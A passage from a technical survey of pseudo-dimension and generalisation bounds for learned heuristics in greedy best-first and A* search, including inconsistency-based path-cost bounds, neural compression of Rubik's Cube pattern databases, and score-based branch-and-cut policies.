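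Counting rankings is therefore not enough for A*. Sakaue and Oki start by fixing N instances. On one instance, g_v can take several values, depending on which paths to *v* the search finds. Each value is the cost of a path that visits no vertex twice, since a loop never lowers a path's cost. At most (n − 1)! such paths lead from the start to a given vertex, so there are at most n · (n − 1)! = n! pairs of a vertex and a possible path cost.

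Every comparison that A* can make on this instance is between two of these pairs. If vertex *v* has path cost *g* and vertex *w* has path cost *g′*, the result of the comparison changes only on the hyperplane

g + ρ_v = g′ + ρ_w.

There are at most n!(n! − 1)/2 such hyperplanes for one instance. Within a region between them, each comparison has the same result for every configuration, so by the same induction as for tree search, all these configurations produce the same history.

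All N instances together have at most m = N · n!(n! − 1)/2 hyperplanes, which divide the *n*-dimensional parameter space into at most 2(em)^n regions. Shattering requires

2^N ≤ 2 · (eN · n!(n! − 1)/2)^n.

The logarithm of the right-hand side is roughly 2n · lg(n!), so the pseudo-dimension is O(n² lg n). For eight vertices, the largest N that satisfies the inequality is 315. The bound is a factor of *n* larger than the one for GBFS because of the number of possible path costs. If each vertex had only one possible path cost per instance, there would be about n²/2 hyperplanes per instance and the bound would fall to O(n lg n).

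### Exploring a vertex more than once

A* sometimes finds a lower-cost path to a vertex it has already explored. Suppose the edge costs are 1 from the start to *a*, 1 from *a* to *b*, 3 from the start to *b*, and 5 from *b* to the goal. Let ρ_a be 5 and all other heuristic values 0. A* explores *b* before *a*, because *b* has score 3 and *a* has score 6, and finds a path to the goal with cost 8. It then explores *a* and finds that *b* can be reached at cost 2. Standard A* *reopens* *b*, moving it from the closed list back to the open list, then explores it again and returns the path of cost 7.

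Without reopening, the search returns the path of cost 8, even though no heuristic value here overestimates the true remaining cost. An admissible heuristic therefore guarantees a cheapest path only if the search reopens vertices. Reopening is unnecessary when the heuristic is consistent, meaning that its value at a vertex never exceeds an edge's cost plus the value at the other end. The heuristic in this example is not consistent, because ρ_a = 5 is greater than 1 + ρ_b = 1. Many implementations still omit reopening because it makes the number of steps grow like 2^n in the worst case.

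The O(n² lg n) bound is the same for both versions. The path cost of *b* is always 3 or 2, no matter how often A* explores *b*, and the proof already covers both costs.

The step-based bound for tree search, of order dκ · lg T for *d* weights, κ steps and T actions per step, does grow with the number of steps. Here *d* is *n*, and T can be about *n* because the algorithm may choose any open vertex. Sakaue and Oki compare the result with their own bounds:

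| Algorithm | Their bound | Step-based bound |
|---|---|---|
| GBFS | n lg n | n² lg n |
| A* without reopening | n² lg n | n² lg n |
| A* with reopening | n² lg n | n · 2^n · lg n |

The step-based proof allows for new comparisons with each new history. GBFS uses one ranking throughout, so its later steps add no boundaries, which saves a factor of *n*. For A* without reopening, the specialised proof gives no better bound than the general one. The depth-based bound for path-wise scores is n³ lg n, which is worse than all three of their bounds.

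### When path costs take few values

A graph has fewer paths when few edges leave each vertex. If at most *d* edges leave each vertex, at most d^k paths lead from the start through *k* intermediate vertices to a given vertex, because each step but the last offers at most *d* choices. Adding these up for all *k* gives at most (n − 1) · d^(n−2) path costs per vertex, and the same argument gives a pseudo-dimension of O(n² lg d). On a grid map with four directions of movement, *d* is 4. For 100 vertices, the counting inequality then gives a bound of about 43,400 instead of 106,700. The new count doesn't help for eight vertices, because 7 · 4^6 = 28,672 is more than 7! = 5,040.

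The count falls much further if all weights are whole numbers up to ℓ. A path without repeated vertices then costs less than nℓ, so each vertex has at most nℓ possible path costs, however many paths there are. This leaves at most n²ℓ pairs instead of n!, and the pseudo-dimension is O(n lg(nℓ)). For eight vertices and unit weights, there are at most 64 pairs and 2,016 hyperplanes per instance, and the inequality gives a bound of 158.

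Sakaue and Oki point out that many graphs meet this condition. Each move in a puzzle counts as one step, and so does each hop between machines on the Internet. Rounded measurements also meet it. For a map with 100 vertices and travel times in whole seconds, up to an hour per edge, ℓ is 3,600 and the bound is about 6,300. With unit weights the bound is about 3,900, so raising ℓ from 1 to 3,600 increases it by less than two thirds.

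Whole-number weights also make A* a finite family of algorithms, as GBFS is. A boundary between *v* and *w* lies where ρ_v − ρ_w equals the difference between two path costs, which is now a whole number between −nℓ and nℓ. The boundaries for every instance therefore come from the same finite collection. For eight vertices and unit weights, 28 pairs of vertices and 15 possible differences from −7 to 7 give 420 hyperplanes for all instances together. Since this number does not depend on N, the bound falls from 158 to 82. For 100 vertices, unit weights and the same ε and δ as before, the union bound gives about 74,000 training instances, four times as many as for GBFS.

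Counting path costs more carefully doesn't help without a condition on the graph. Sakaue and Oki give an example in which every pair of vertices has an edge and the *i*-th edge has weight 2^(i−1). In binary, the cost of a path has a 1 for each edge it uses and a 0 for each other edge, so no two paths have the same cost. For example, with four vertices *s*, *a*, *b* and *t*, and weights 1 for *sa*, 2 for *sb*, 4 for *st*, 8 for *ab*, 16 for *at* and 32 for *bt*, the five paths from *s* to *t* cost 4, 17, 26, 34 and 41. In general, each vertex has at least (n − 2)! different possible path costs, which is close to the upper bound used in the proof.

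### A set of n − 4 instances that can be shattered

The 96 shattered instances on 100 vertices from the discussion of pseudo-dimension are one case of Sakaue and Oki's lower bound, which uses n − 4 shattered instances on *n* vertices, with path length as the utility. All edges have weight 1. The vertices are the start, the goal, a detour vertex *r*, and n − 3 others numbered from 1. In instance *i*, the start has an edge to every numbered vertex. Vertices with numbers below *i* are dead ends, vertex *i* leads to *r* and from there to the goal, and vertices with numbers above *i* lead directly to the goal. A search that reaches the goal through vertex *i* returns a path of length 3, and one that reaches it through a higher-numbered vertex returns a path of length 2.

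Take any subset S of the n − 4 instances. The following values make the search take the long path on exactly the instances in S:

- *r* and the goal have value 0;
- vertex *i* has value i + 2 if instance *i* is in S;
- the last numbered vertex, n − 3, has value n − 1;
- all other numbered vertices have value *n*.

The search tries the vertices in S in increasing order and then vertex n − 3. In instance *i*, any vertices in S below *i* are dead ends, so trying them does no harm. If *i* is in S, the search comes to it next, finds *r* with value 0, and follows it to the goal. If *i* isn't in S, the next vertex is a higher one, which leads directly to the goal. Vertex n − 3 ensures there is always such a vertex.

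With eight vertices there are four instances. For S = {2, 3}, vertices 2, 3 and 5 have values 4, 5 and 7, while vertices 1 and 4 have value 8:

| Instance | Dead ends | Leads to *r* | Lead to the goal | Explored after the start | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 2, *r* | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 3 | 4, 5 | 2, 3, *r* | 3 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 5 | 2, 3, 5 | 2 |

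A* behaves the same way as GBFS here. All numbered vertices have path cost 1, so A* expands them in order of their heuristic values alone. Once A* has reached *r*, the score of *r* is 2 and the score of the goal is then 3, while every numbered vertex still on the open list has a score of at least 4.

With a threshold of 2.5, the four instances produce all 16 patterns as S varies, so the pseudo-dimension is at least 4. In general, it is at least n − 4 for both algorithms, even with unit weights. In these graphs, n − 3 edges leave the start, so the construction doesn't apply directly to road maps, where only a few edges leave each junction.

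### The gap between n and n²

The lower bound is close to the upper bounds for GBFS and for A* with whole-number weights, but far below the general bound for A*:

| Bound on the pseudo-dimension | 8 vertices | 100 vertices |
|---|---|---|
| At least, for both algorithms | 4 | 96 |
| At most, for GBFS | 15 | 524 |
| At most, for A* with unit weights | 158 | about 3,900 |
| At most, for A* with any weights | 315 | about 106,700 |

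The lower and upper bounds differ by a factor of order lg *n* for GBFS, and also for A* with whole-number weights if the largest weight is at most a fixed power of *n*. For A* with arbitrary weights, the bounds are of order *n* and *n*² lg *n*, and Sakaue and Oki call closing this gap a major open problem.

The example with powers of two shows that the number of hyperplanes can be enormous, so a better upper bound would need a new kind of proof that uses their special form. Each hyperplane involves only two of the *n* values, and all hyperplanes for the same two vertices are parallel, whereas the general region count allows hyperplanes in any position.

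A better lower bound is also hard to find. The existing construction encodes one yes-or-no choice per vertex by giving the vertex a low or a high value. A lower bound near n² would require each value to encode about *n* independent choices, much as the single parameter in the binary-digit example encodes arbitrarily many. The bound for whole-number weights implies that this requires weights that are extremely fine-grained or extremely large. With 100 vertices and the bound's constants set to 1, n · lg(nℓ) reaches n² only when ℓ is about 10^28.

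The gap matters less in practice, because the earlier count of 64-bit settings limits the pseudo-dimension to 64n whatever the weights. The quadratic bound applies to an idealised A* with exact real numbers, and it is an open question whether this version needs that many instances.

No published work appears to have narrowed the gap. *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2025) still gives n² log n as the bound for general A*, and gets better bounds by restricting the graphs or the heuristics.

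### Sharing parameters between vertices

Even the bound for GBFS is impractical on large graphs if every vertex has its own learned value. For a road map with a million junctions, the union bound over all rankings gives a sample size of about 640 million training instances at ε = 0.1. A designer can reduce this number by computing the values from fewer parameters.

Sakaue and Oki analyse a heuristic that is a weighted sum of a vertex's features. Suppose each vertex is a state of a machine with 20 on/off switches. There are about a million states, but the heuristic has only 21 parameters, one weight per switch and a constant. The parameter settings that give two states the same heuristic value form a hyperplane in 21-dimensional space, so the million states give about 5.5 × 10^11 hyperplanes. They are the same for every instance, and counting the regions they form shows that the pseudo-dimension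 for GBFS is at most 850. If each state had its own learned value instead, counting the possible rankings of the states would give a bound of about 19 million.

For A* with unit weights, the same approach gives about 1,900. In general, with L features, the bounds are O(L lg n) for GBFS and O(L lg(nℓ)) for A* with whole-number weights up to ℓ.

For A* with arbitrary weights, sharing parameters doesn't remove the large factor. The number of path costs depends on the graph, and its logarithm is still of order n lg n when only 21 parameters are left to tune. Sakaue and Oki leave open whether a bound that grows only with powers of lg n is possible here. On an actual computer it is, because 21 parameters of 64 bits each have at most 2^1,344 settings, which gives a bound of 1,344. The more likely weakness of such a small family is that a weighted sum of switches may estimate the remaining distance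 poorly.

*Pattern databases* also share values between vertices, and provide admissible heuristics for puzzles by ignoring part of the puzzle and solving the rest. A Rubik's Cube has about 4.33 × 10^19 states, but its eight corner pieces have only 88,179,840 arrangements. A search outwards from the solved position finds the exact distance to each corner arrangement, and a table stores the results. During A*, the heuristic value of a full state is the table entry for its corners. This value never overestimates the true distance, because any sequence of moves that solves the whole cube also solves the corners.

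Futuhi and Sturtevant consider heuristics learned on such a table. Vertices with the same abstract state share a value, so a table with *m* entries has *m* parameters. They assume a fixed grach in which all edges have the same cost, scaled to 1. Path costs are then whole numbers below *n*, and comparing vertices from two different abstract states gives boundaries where the difference of the states' values is a whole number between −*n* and *n*. This gives about 2*n* hyperplanes for each of the *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs of states. Comparing vertices with the same abstract state adds no boundary, because the result depends only on their path costs. With about *nm*² hyperplanes in *m* dimensions, the pseudo-dimension is O(*m* log *n*).

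The paper states that the number of regions is of order (2n + 1)^m. This is too low in general for this many hyperplanes, but the standard region count leads to a bound of the same order.

Without a pattern database, the same argument gives O(n log n), which matches Sakaue and Oki's result for whole-number weights. This is not informative when the graph and the goal are both fixed. Instances then differ only in their start, so there are at most n − 1 of them, and no family can shatter more instances than exist. The bound O(m log n) does improve on n − 1 when *m* is much smaller than *n*, as it is for the Rubik's Cube. The table sets all constants to 1:

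| Pieces in the pattern | Abstract states, *m* | Average heuristic value | m · lg n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 edges | 3,041,280 | 6.75 | 2.0 × 10^8 |
| 6 edges | 42,577,920 | 7.65 | 2.8 × 10^9 |
| 8 corners | 88,179,840 | 8.76 | 5.8 × 10^9 |
| 7 edges | 510,935,040 | 8.51 | 3.3 × 10^10 |

These figures are all far below n − 1, which is about 4 × 10^19, but still much too large to be useful as sample sizes. For the smallest pattern, a gap of a tenth of H would take about 20 billion solved cubes. Filling in the table exactly requires searching only three million abstract states.

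In their experiments, Futuhi and Sturtevant train a neural network to reproduce the complete table in less memory. For the corner pattern, the network takes up 1.89 megabytes instead of 44, and its average heuristic value is 8.76, the same as the full table's. The classical way to shrink a table is to merge groups of entries and keep the lowest value in each. A merged table about the same size as the network has an average value of only 6.84. A* needs high values to rule out unpromising states, and a search test generated fewer than half as many states with the network as with the merged table.

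The network is described as fully admissible, but its reported overestimation rate of 3 in 10 million corresponds to about 26 of the 88 million entries. A designer can find these overestimates by comparing the network with the full table, so this use of learning doesn't need a bound on the number of training instances.

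## How far A* paths are from optimal

The pseudo-dimension bound of order n² · lg n for A* covers every performance measure that depends on the search history. One of these measures, the *extra cost*, has a smaller bound. The extra cost is the cost of the path that A* returns minus the cost of a cheapest path. It is 0 if the heuristic is admissible and the search reopens vertices, but learned heuristics often overestimate.

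The extra cost depends on the order in which A* explores vertices, and therefore on all the path costs it compares. Sakaue and Oki avoid this difficulty by using an upper bound B_ρ(x) on the extra cost that is a simpler function of the heuristic values. The expected extra cost is then at most the expected value of B_ρ, which is at most the training average of B_ρ plus its generalisation gap. This gap is small if the functions B_ρ have a small pseudo-dimension. The drawback is that the training average of B_ρ can be well above that of the extra cost.

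### Inconsistency along a cheapest path

The *inconsistency* of an edge from *v* to *c* with weight *w* is max(ρ_v − ρ_c − w, 0), the amount by which the heuristic ρ violates consistency on that edge. Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer (2014), in *Worst-Case Solution Quality Analysis When Not Re-Expanding Nodes in Best-First Search*, proved that if A* does not reopen nodes, the path it returns is longer than a shortest path by at most the sum of the inconsistencies along any shortest path, excluding the first edge.

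The graph from the discussion of reopening illustrates the bound. Edges cost 1 from the start to *a*, 1 from *a* to *b* and 5 from *b* to the goal, so the path through *a* and *b* costs 7. A direct edge also connects the start to *b*. The heuristic value ρ_a is 5 and all others are 0. The edge from *a* to *b* has inconsistency 5 − 0 − 1 = 4, and the edge from *b* to the goal has inconsistency 0, so the extra cost is at most 4.

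When the direct edge costs 3, as before, the extra cost without reopening is 1. If the direct edge costs 5.9, *b* has score 5.9 and *a* has score 6, so A* still explores *b* first and returns a path of cost 10.9. The extra cost is then 3.9, almost equal to the bound. If the direct edge costs more than 6, A* explores *a* first and finds the cheapest path.

The first edge doesn't count because A* always explores the start first, so the next vertex on the cheapest path gets its correct path cost immediately. Raising the start's heuristic value to 100 would give the first edge an inconsistency of 94 without changing the search.

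The proof uses the fact that when A* takes the goal off the open list, at least one vertex *v* of the optimal path is still on the list, and its score g_v + ρ_v is at least the goal's. If the goal's heuristic value is 0, the returned path therefore costs at most g_v + ρ_v. This bound can exceed the optimal cost because the path found to *v* may be suboptimal and because ρ_v may overestimate the remaining cost.

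The inconsistencies between *v* and the goal bound the overestimate, because along each edge the heuristic value can fall by at most the edge's weight plus its inconsistency. The inconsistencies before *v* bound the error in its path cost. This error arises only if A* explores a vertex too early, while an earlier vertex of the cheapest path is still waiting with a higher score because of its high heuristic value. The inconsistencies between these two vertices limit the resulting error. Together, the two bounds count the inconsistency of each edge after the first at most once.

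Valenzano and colleagues show that the bound is tight. Around any path with any heuristic values, they can build a graph on which the extra cost comes arbitrarily close to the bound. In practice the bound can be very loose. They ran A* on 35,360 path-finding problems on grid maps, multiplying a consistent heuristic by 10 to speed up the search. Without reopening, the paths cost 18% more than the cheapest ones on average, while the bound allowed 475%. With reopening, they cost 12% more, but the search made about eleven times as many explorations.

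Their theorem doesn't automatically extend to A* with reopening, because reopening sometimes leads to a worse path. Their proof also relies on explored vertices staying on the closed list. Sakaue and Oki instead track the vertices explored at least once. This list never shrinks, so they get the same bound with or without reopening. Their version also allows a nonzero heuristic value at the goal.

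### A smaller class of functions

On a fixed instance, the cheapest path and its edge weights don't depend on the heuristic, provided a fixed rule breaks ties. The inconsistency of each edge on this path is 0 on one side of the hyperplane ρ_v − ρ_c = w and linear on the other, so the sum of these inconsistencies is piecewise linear, with at most one boundary per edge. The history of an A* search, by contrast, can depend on comparisons between factorially many path costs.

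Sakaue and Oki apply the piecewise theorem with linear pieces and hyperplane boundaries. The dimensions V and P are both n + 1 and there are O(n²) boundaries, so the pseudo-dimension is O(n lg n). For 100 vertices, counting regions directly gives a bound of about 1,800, compared with 106,700 for A* in general.

The uniform convergence theorem also requires a cap Ĥ on the inconsistency, but the inconsistency can be arbitrarily large if the heuristic values are unrestricted. Sakaue and Oki give an example in which the cap is reasonable. Suppose that all edge weights lie between 0 and ℓ, and a designer estimates each weight within the same range and sets ρ_v to the cost of the cheapest path from *v* to the goal under these estimates. The total inconsistency is then at most the sum of the estimation errors along the true cheapest path, which is at most ℓ(n − 2). This is close to the largest possible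 extra cost, ℓ(n − 1).

The average inconsistency is also easier to minimise than the average extra cost. Over the training set, it is a scaled sum of terms that are each the larger of a linear function and 0, so it is convex and every local minimum is global. Suppose the direct edge in the example costs 4.9 and the search doesn't reopen vertices. The extra cost jumps from 0 to 2.9 as ρ_a rises past 3.9, while the inconsistency is 0 until ρ_a reaches 1 and then rises steadily, reaching 2.9 at ρ_a = 3.9.

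However, setting every heuristic value to 0 already minimises both quantities. A* then explores vertices in order of path cost, like Dijkstra's algorithm, and always returns an optimal path, but it may explore most of the graph. A designer therefore has to balance path cost against search effort, and the smaller pseudo-dimension applies only to path cost.

### Comparing the two guarantees

Ignoring logarithmic factors and the term for δ, the two guarantees on the expected extra cost are:

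- direct: training average of the extra cost, plus an error of order H · √(n²/N);
- through inconsistency: training average of the inconsistency, plus an error of order Ĥ · √(n/N).

The second guarantee has a smaller error but a larger training average, so it is better as long as the errors differ by more than the training averages do. If H and Ĥ are similar and the training averages differ by *g*, this holds for N up to roughly (H·n/g)².

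The table uses 100 vertices, pseudo-dimensions of 106,700 and 1,800, H = Ĥ = 1, δ = 0.05 and constants of 1. It assumes training averages of 0.02 for the extra cost and 0.12 for the inconsistency.

| Training instances | Direct guarantee | Guarantee through inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.29 | 0.54 |
| 1 million | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 100 million | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The direct guarantee becomes the tighter of the two at about 8 million instances. With 10,000 instances it is useless, because it is at least 1 and the extra cost can't exceed 1 anyway. If the inconsistency were about 26 times the extra cost, as on the grid maps, the direct guarantee would become tighter at about 310,000 instances, where both guarantees are about 0.6.

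The inconsistency bound also has less of an advantage when the direct bound is smaller. With unit weights, the pseudo-dimension for A* is at most about 3,900, and the crossover in the table's example falls to about 40,000 instances. With 64-bit heuristic values, the limit is 6,400 and the crossover is at about 140,000. The inconsistency bound therefore helps most when weights are arbitrary, data are scarce and the heuristic is nearly consistent on the training instances.

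### The largest overestimate

Futuhi and Sturtevant give a different bound for A* with reopening. If the goal's heuristic value is 0, the extra cost is at most the largest value of ρ_v − h\*(v) over the vertices *v* of a cheapest path, where h\*(v) is the true remaining cost from *v*.

With reopening, whenever A* is about to return a path, the open list contains a vertex on the cheapest path whose recorded cost from the start is already correct. This removes one of the two errors in the earlier proof, leaving only the overestimate at that vertex. The table compares the two bounds on the four-vertex graph, where the true remaining cost from *a* is 6.

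| ρ_a | Direct edge to *b* | Inconsistency | Largest overestimate | Extra cost without reopening | Extra cost with reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 4 | 0 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 9 | 4.9 | 8 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 9.9 | 8 | 3 | 7.9 | 0 |

If A* doesn't reopen nodes, the extra cost can exceed the largest overestimate, as it does in three of the four rows. Reopening nodes prevents this, though the extra cost in the third row comes close to the limit.

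The overestimate at a vertex is at most the sum of the inconsistencies from that vertex to the goal. The largest overestimate among vertices other than the start is therefore at most the inconsistency sum. Futuhi and Sturtevant include the start in their maximum, but the inconsistency sum leaves out the first edge, so their bound can be larger. If the start has value 100 and every other vertex has value 0, their bound on this graph is 93 and the inconsistency sum is 0. The start can safely be left out because A* has already explored it by the time it returns a path, and the open vertex in the proof comes after it.

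The difference between the bounds is largest for noisy heuristics, which learning tends to produce. For example, a cheapest path might have 20 edges of cost 1, with a heuristic that is alternately 1 too low and 1 too high along the path and correct at the goal. Every second edge then has an inconsistency of 2, except the last, which has 1. The inconsistencies add up to 19, but the largest overestimate is 1, however long the path is.

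Futuhi and Sturtevant prove that the pseudo-dimension of this measure is also O(n log n), and their appendix notes that this is no sharper than Sakaue and Oki's result. A direct count also bounds the pseudo-dimension, because the largest overestimate exceeds a threshold *r* exactly when ρ_v > h\*(v) + r for some vertex on the path. For N instances, this gives at most N breakpoints for each heuristic value and at most (N + 1)^n boxes. For 100 vertices, the pseudo-dimension is therefore at most 996, a little over half the bound for inconsistency. The measure is also convex in the heuristic values, because it is a maximum of linear functions.

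### Training a network not to overestimate

In their Rubik's Cube experiments, Futuhi and Sturtevant compress pattern databases into neural networks. Each move adds 1 to the path length, so the possible heuristic values are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the network assigns a probability to each.

The usual way to train such a network is to minimise the cross-entropy, −log p, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct value. This treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Futuhi and Sturtevant's loss, Cross-Entropy Admissibility (CEA), also gives credit for probability on lower values. For a state with correct value h\*, it is

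−log Σ (k/h\*)^β · p_k − η · log p_h\*,

where the sum runs over the values *k* from 1 to h\*. The weight (k/h\*)^β gives less credit to values further below h\*, and lowering β makes underestimates cheaper. The second term is ordinary cross-entropy with a small weight η, such as 0.01.

Suppose the correct value is 8 and two networks each give it probability 0.6. The first puts the remaining 0.4 on 9, and the second puts it on 7. The cross-entropy is 0.51 for both. With β = 1 and η = 0.01, the CEA loss is about 0.52 for the first network and 0.06 for the second, because the loss credits the second network's underestimate with 7/8 × 0.4 = 0.35.

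Training starts with β = 1. Whenever the loss and the overestimation rate have both stopped improving, Futuhi and Sturtevant lower β and η. They compare the trained network with a network of the same size trained on cross-entropy, and with a merged table of about the same size, which never overestimates.

| Pattern | Full table, average value | CEA network: average, overestimated entries | Cross-entropy network: average, overestimated entries | Merged table, average value |
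|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corners | 8.76 | 8.76, 3 in 10 million | 8.76, 0.2% | 6.84 |
| 7 edges | 8.51 | 7.45, 2 in 100,000 | 8.44, 1.4% | 6.83 |
| 6 edges | 7.65 | 6.92, 9 in 100,000 | 7.46, 9% | 6.68 |
| 6 edges minus 4 edges | 1.90 | 1.31, 3 in 1 million | 1.89, 15% | 1.05 |

In the last row, the network learns only the difference between the six-edge table and a smaller four-edge table, and the search adds the predicted difference to the four-edge table's value. The distribution of these differences implies that the four-edge table has an average value of about 5.75, not the 6.75 that the paper reports. The combined heuristic therefore averages about 7.06, slightly higher than the 6.92 average of the network that learns the six-edge table directly. It also needs more memory, with 3.2 megabytes for the network and 1.5 for the small table, compared with 1.95 megabytes for the direct network.

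The CEA loss reduces the overestimation rate by a factor of 700 to 50,000, depending on the pattern. The average value does not fall for the corner pattern, but for the seven-edge pattern it falls from 8.44 to 7.45, which removes most of the network's advantage over the merged table. The seven-edge network still overestimates about 10,000 entries. The paper's conclusion gives the overestimation rate as below one in a million, but this is true only for the corner pattern.

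Smaller networks also work well on the corners. A 0.86-megabyte network, 51 times smaller than the full table, has an average value of 8.75 and the same overestimation rate as the larger network. A 0.24-megabyte network has an average of 8.24 and overestimates one entry in a thousand.

The effect on path cost is probably smaller than these rates suggest. A table entry is a lower bound on the distance in the full puzzle, so a network value that exceeds the table entry may still be below the true distance. If the search reopens vertices and no value on a cheapest path exceeds the true distance by more than 1, the solution is at most one move longer than optimal.

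Futuhi and Sturtevant's *A Parallel CPU-GPU Framework for Cost-Bounded DFS* (2025) describes earlier ways to remove the remaining errors. A 2008 method stores every overestimated state in a separate table, which would add about 26 entries for the corner network. A 2022 method trains several networks, takes an estimate from the low end of each network's probability distribution, and uses the lowest.

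### Training on the complete table

Futuhi and Sturtevant draw their training batches from the complete table, which has 88 million entries for the corners. Random sampling misses many entries, but there is no separate set of unseen states. The overestimation rates therefore measure how well a network compresses an existing table, and they don't predict how often a network would overestimate on a puzzle too large to tabulate.

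This also affects how to read Futuhi and Sturtevant's plot of the generalisation gap for the largest overestimate. The gap stays below about 1.75 moves and falls as the number of training instances, N, grows to 80 million. They take the shape of the curve to confirm the 1/√N rate in their theorem. But 80 million is 91% of the number of entries in the table, so the training average and the average over the whole table would be close for almost any method.

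The size of the gap doesn't test the theorem either. With 88 million heuristic values, a largest value of 11 and constants of 1, the theorem's error term at 80 million instances is about 11.5 moves. This exceeds the largest value in the table, so any measured gap would be consistent with the theorem. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a 1/√N rate for a single heuristic fixed in advance, so the shape of the curve is little evidence about uniform convergence over all heuristics.

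*Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (Sahay, 2026) trains networks without a table of exact distances. Each network learns from its own estimates for neighbouring states, and the loss multiplies the squared error by 100 when a prediction is too high. Sahay then scrambles the solved puzzle by a known number of moves to produce validation states, finds the largest amount by which a prediction exceeds the number of moves, and subtracts this amount from all predictions.

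The tests found no overestimates. Compared with standard heuristics, the search explored 83% fewer states on a 2×2 Rubik's Cube, 20% fewer on a small version of the puzzle Lights Out and 2% fewer on the 8-puzzle. The base heuristic for the cube is easy to beat because it is 0 everywhere.

Sahay presents the result as evidence about the tested distribution, not as a universal guarantee. If a test of 10,000 independent states finds no overestimates, the true rate on that distribution is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, so there could still be hundreds of overestimates per million states.

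The correction can be smaller than the largest true overestimate, even on the validation states, although Sahay calls it conservative. It is computed by comparing predictions with the number of scrambling moves, which is an upper bound on the true distance. Suppose ten random moves leave a puzzle eight moves from solved and the network predicts nine. The prediction is one too high, but it is below ten, so this state does not increase the correction.

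## Neural-network policies and instance-dependent heuristics

Learning one heuristic value per vertex suits a firm that sends drivers through the same roads to the same depot every day. Most learned search instead uses a neural network trained to compute the value from features of the vertex, such as its straight-line distance to the goal. The same network can then handle a second depot, a closed road or another city. Sakaue and Oki leave such heuristics out of their analysis because analysing them would require an argument specific to the model that computes the values.

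The parameters here are the network's weights, and bounding the pseudo-dimension requires counting the regions of weight space within which the search runs identically on every training instance.

### Regions of weight space

The networks consist of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through an activation function, usually ReLU, which maps z to max(0, z). A network has L hidden layers, U hidden units and W weights, including the constants.

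The smallest case has one unit and two weights, *u* and *v*, and gives a vertex with feature *x* the heuristic value v · max(0, ux). In the four-vertex graph of the opening section, vertex *a* has path cost 1 and vertex *b* has path cost 3. If their features are 2 and 1 and *u* is positive, A* explores *a* first when 1 + 2uv < 3 + uv, which means uv < 2. If *u* is zero or negative, both heuristic values are 0 and A* still explores *a* first. On a day when the edge to *b* costs 2, the condition for positive *u* is uv < 1. These two instances produce three behaviours, and the boundaries between them are curves because the conditions depend on the product uv.

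Extra layers add another kind of boundary in weight space, where a unit switches between 0 and a positive output. The position of a second-layer unit's boundary depends on which first-layer units are on. A proof therefore divides weight space into regions one layer at a time and multiplies the numbers of regions, so the bounds depend on the depth L.

### A search as a sequence of scored decisions

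Cheng and Basu analyse networks that score the candidates at every decision. Their model extends the 2021 tree-search model from weighted sums to other scoring functions. The model has at most *M* rounds, each with *d* kinds of decision, such as selecting a node, adding cuts and choosing a variable. Decision *k* has at most ρ_k candidates and a scoring function with its own weights. Each action adds a penalty to a running total, which equals the size of the branch-and-cut tree if the penalty is 2 for each split, 1 for each round of cuts and 0 for selecting a node.

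The scores must be piecewise polynomial in the weights. More exactly, for any Q scores (with Q not too small), weight space must split into at most Γ · Q^γ regions, and within each region every score must be a fixed polynomial of degree at most β. For a weighted sum of features, one region is enough and the degree is 1. For a ReLU network, γ is LW and β is L.

The preprint, *Generalization Guarantees for Learning Branch-and-Cut Policies in Integer Programming*, gives the proof. With one kind of decision and ρ candidates, it goes as follows:

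1. An instance has at most 1 + ρ + … + ρ^(M−1) reachable states at which a decision takes place, and so fewer than ρ^(M+1) pairs of a state and a candidate. N instances have at most Q = N · ρ^(M+1) such pairs, each with its own score.
2. Weight space splits into at most Γ · Q^γ regions where all these scores are fixed polynomials.
3. Within a region, the difference between two candidates' scores at the same state is also a polynomial. There are at most Qρ/2 differences, and their signs divide the region into at most 2(eQρβ/W)^W pieces.
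4. Within a piece, every comparison has the same result for all weights, so the total cost is constant by the same induction as for linear scores.

N instances can be shattered only if 2^N is at most the number of pieces, so when M is large, N is at most on the order of (γ + W) · M · log ρ. With several kinds of decision, the sum of the log ρ_k replaces log ρ.

For linear scores, the pseudo-dimension is O(W · M · Σ log ρ_k). The 2021 bound for tree search had an additional W log W term, which the new proof avoids because the count in step 3 divides by W inside the brackets. That term was larger than the other one only if there were more weights than possible action sequences. The bound falls by a factor of three for a single choice among 100 candidates with 10,000 features, but hardly changes for a search with hundreds of decisions.

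For ReLU networks, the bound is

O((Σ L_k·W_k) · (M · Σ log ρ_k + log Σ U_k)).

The theorem assumes a finite list of candidates and a next state that depends only on the current state and the action, so it doesn't cover randomised solvers. It also excludes some networks in use, such as a 2022 cut-selection model with an attention mechanism, which normally uses exponentials and so isn't piecewise polynomial.

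### A network with 171 weights

Linear scores are easier to learn, but sometimes no choice of positive weights makes them select the better cut. Suppose a program maximises x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ = 9.5, where both variables are non-negative and x₂ must be a whole number. The cut 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ ≤ 7.5 lowers the bound from 9.5 to 9, while the cut x₂ ≤ 9.25 lowers it only to 9.25. The second cut is weaker, but it has higher efficacy (0.25 against 0.1) and higher objective parallelism (1 against 0.8), so every positive weighting of these two scores prefers it. Cheng and Basu (2025) use relaxations like this one to argue for non-linear scores in *Generalization Guarantees for Learning Score-Based Branch-and-Cut Policies*, the slides of a conference talk.

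A network that takes the four SCIP scores as input and has two hidden layers of ten units has 50 + 110 + 11 = 171 weights, so LW is 342. The table applies the bounds, with their constants set to 1, to a solver that chooses among 100 variables at each split.

| Splits allowed | Linear scores, 4 weights | Network, 171 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 3,750 |
| 1,000 | 27,000 | 2.3 million |
| 1 million | 27 million | 2.3 billion |

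With 1,000 splits, a generalisation gap of a tenth of the cap would take about 230 million training instances. The explicit constants in the preprint's proof make the pseudo-dimension bound about four times larger. Restricting the network to cuts at the root helps because M then counts only the cuts. Choosing five cuts in each of ten rounds, from a pool of 100 candidates, gives a bound of about 115,000, however large the tree grows.

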